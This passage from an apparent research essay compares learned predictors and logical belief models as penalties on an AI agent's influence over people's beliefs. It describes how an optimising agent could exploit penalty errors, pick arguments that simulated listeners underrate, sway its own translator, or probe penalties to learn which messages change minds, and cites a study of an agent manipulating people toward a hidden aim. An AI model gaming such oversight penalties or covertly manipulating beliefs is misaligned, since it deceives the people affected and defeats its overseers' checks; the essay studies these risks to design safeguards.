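The closest precedent for using a learned model in a penalty is *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which concerns preferences rather than beliefs. They trained a model on users' past choices to predict how a new recommender would change what users like. Their measure compares how well the chosen items suit the user's new preferences with how well the same items suit a baseline, meaning the preferences the user would have had otherwise. They tried two baselines: the user's initial preferences and the preferences that would develop under random recommendations. In simulations, the learned model predicted changes almost as well as a model built with knowledge of how the users worked, and a recommender trained with the penalty caused fewer unwanted shifts. However, the simulated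 users chose items by a known rule, which real people may not follow.

### The effect of disclosing manipulation

People's beliefs about the sender also affect how far a message moves them. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people received advice from an agent with a harmful hidden aim. For about half of them, the interface labelled manipulative replies from the third one onwards, explained the tactic and named the aim it might serve. People who had these labels moved 3.3 points towards the agent's aim on average, compared with 15.3 points for people who didn't. Both groups became about 11 points more confident in their ratings.

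In a plausibility action model, the labels would make "the agent is wrong" a more plausible event, so the agent's later statements would have less effect. A learned predictor whose only input is the agent's messages would miss this change. Smith and colleagues did not test the labels on an honest agent, so the experiment does not show whether the labels would also lead people to reject good advice.

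Designers also cannot count on people to detect manipulation unaided. Even with the labels, participants challenged the agent's motives in fewer than one in twenty of their messages. The labels came from the agent's own record of the tactic it had planned to use, because inferring the tactics from the text had failed. A language model's inferences hardly agreed with those of two human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other.

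### Comparing learned estimates with logical models

Learned estimates are weakest on nested beliefs. All these experiments involved one person and one AI system, and none measured what participants believed about each other's beliefs. A designer could ask Ben what he thinks Ana believes, but detecting the deception caused by a secret message to Ana would require comparing his answer with hers rather than with his own earlier answer. A logical model makes this comparison automatically and can handle beliefs nested several levels deeper, provided that the designer is right about who noticed what and how deeply people reason.

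Experiments have the advantage for counterfactual baselines because a random control group shows what people believe without the agent, so researchers don't have to work out how people interpret the agent's silence. But the control group shows this only for the group as a whole, and a stepwise baseline would need a new control group at each step. A learned predictor can estimate a baseline for one person, but only if its training data include people whom the agent left alone. Shen and colleagues' data include no such people, since everyone talked to an AI system. A logical model can compute any baseline the designer describes, including one in which nobody ever switched the agent on, but its assumptions about what people would have heard from other sources may be wrong.

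Errors matter more when an agent optimises against them, so a predictor that is right on average can still fail badly as part of a penalty. Suppose an agent can choose between 100 messages, each of which would move Ana by 15 points, and a predictor estimates each effect with an independent random error that has a standard deviation of 5. The lowest of the 100 estimates will be about 2.5 points. An agent that minimises the penalty will choose that message, whose predicted impact is about a sixth of its real impact.

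Moore and colleagues found errors of this kind in language models that played the listener. The simulated listeners changed their beliefs more when a crude persuader only repeated that a claim was true or false than when GPT-5 gave arguments. In one case, a listener's belief that governments should have the right to censor the Internet rose from 0.03 to 0.92 after simple repetition, but stayed at 0.03 after GPT-5's arguments. If the penalty used such a listener to predict belief changes, an agent could use the more sophisticated arguments without losing reward. Chen and colleagues found that new material made replies more persuasive to people but less persuasive to language models, which would give an agent another way to change people's beliefs with only a small penalty.

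Logical models also have errors that an agent could exploit. For example, most of them assign no impact to repeating a claim or presenting a proof. But these errors follow from the models' definitions, so a designer can find them in advance and add a rule for each, whereas a language model's errors may go unnoticed until an agent finds them.

A logical model is also easier to inspect. If a penalty rises by 1, the designer can see which formula changed and which event changed it, whereas a language model gives a number and perhaps an explanation that does not reflect how it reached that number. Inspectable models need not be less accurate. Moore and colleagues built a listener around a Bayesian network, which assigns each belief a probability and uses a fixed rule to update related beliefs when evidence about one arrives. Compared with the final beliefs of real people who had started from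 similar positions, the listener's had an average error of 0.143, against 0.145 for an ordinary language model. Its beliefs also changed less in response to the crude persuader than to GPT-5. But someone has to build a network for each topic, and the networks did not include beliefs about other people's beliefs.

### A combined design

A designer could estimate people's initial beliefs from data and use a logical model to compute what follows. Parts of this proposal already exist, but none of the studies below tests it as an impact penalty. In *ToM-LM* (2024), a language model translates a question about people's beliefs into symbols, and a separate program does the reasoning. *DEL-ToM* (2025) uses action models and product update to work out step by step how beliefs change in a story. In Moore and colleagues' listener, a language model splits each message into separate claims, and a fixed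 rule updates the beliefs.

For a penalty, the design would have four steps:

1. Questionnaires or a learned model give a probability for each possible starting belief state.
2. A language model translates the agent's proposed message into an action model, which specifies who will hear it, who will notice, and how far each person trusts the agent.
3. A program applies the update to each starting state, does the same for the baseline, and averages the distances.
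4. The designer regularly measures the beliefs of a random sample of people and a control group, and corrects the estimates.

Suppose the agent is considering telling Ben privately that p is true. A survey suggests that half of the people in his position are undecided, 30% believe ¬p and 20% already believe p. On the eight-formula list, accepting the message changes the truth value of one formula for someone who is undecided, two for someone who believes ¬p and none for someone who already believes p. If past data show that undecided people accept such messages but only half of those who believe ¬p do, the expected distance is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 2, or 0.8. Assuming that everyone accepts the message would give 1.1.

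Data on what people notice can change which action the agent prefers. When its task was to inform Ana, the agent chose a public announcement over a private message if the extra penalty s for Ben's false belief about her was greater than 2. Suppose observations show that Ben notices private messages 30% of the time and then realises that Ana has learned whether p is true. The expected extra penalty for a private message then falls from s to 0.7s, so the agent prefers the announcement only if s is greater than about 2.9.

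The translation is probably the weakest step. If the agent can influence the translator, it could choose words whose implications the translator misses, so the translator should be a separate system that the agent cannot train against. The designer also has to convert ratings from 0 to 100 into yes-or-no or ranked beliefs, and would need data to choose the cut-offs.

Anyone who wants to manipulate people can also use accurate estimates of their beliefs, as Moore and colleagues warn about their own simulator. A designer could limit this risk by giving the agent only the final penalty, not the estimates, but an agent that can request many penalties could still learn which messages change people's minds.

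An experiment could test the design by having an agent tell one member of a pair some news, either secretly or while the other watches, and tell other pairs nothing. Both members of every pair would then answer questions about the news and each other's beliefs. If the combined model predicted the answers no better than a language model alone, the logical part would not be worth including.
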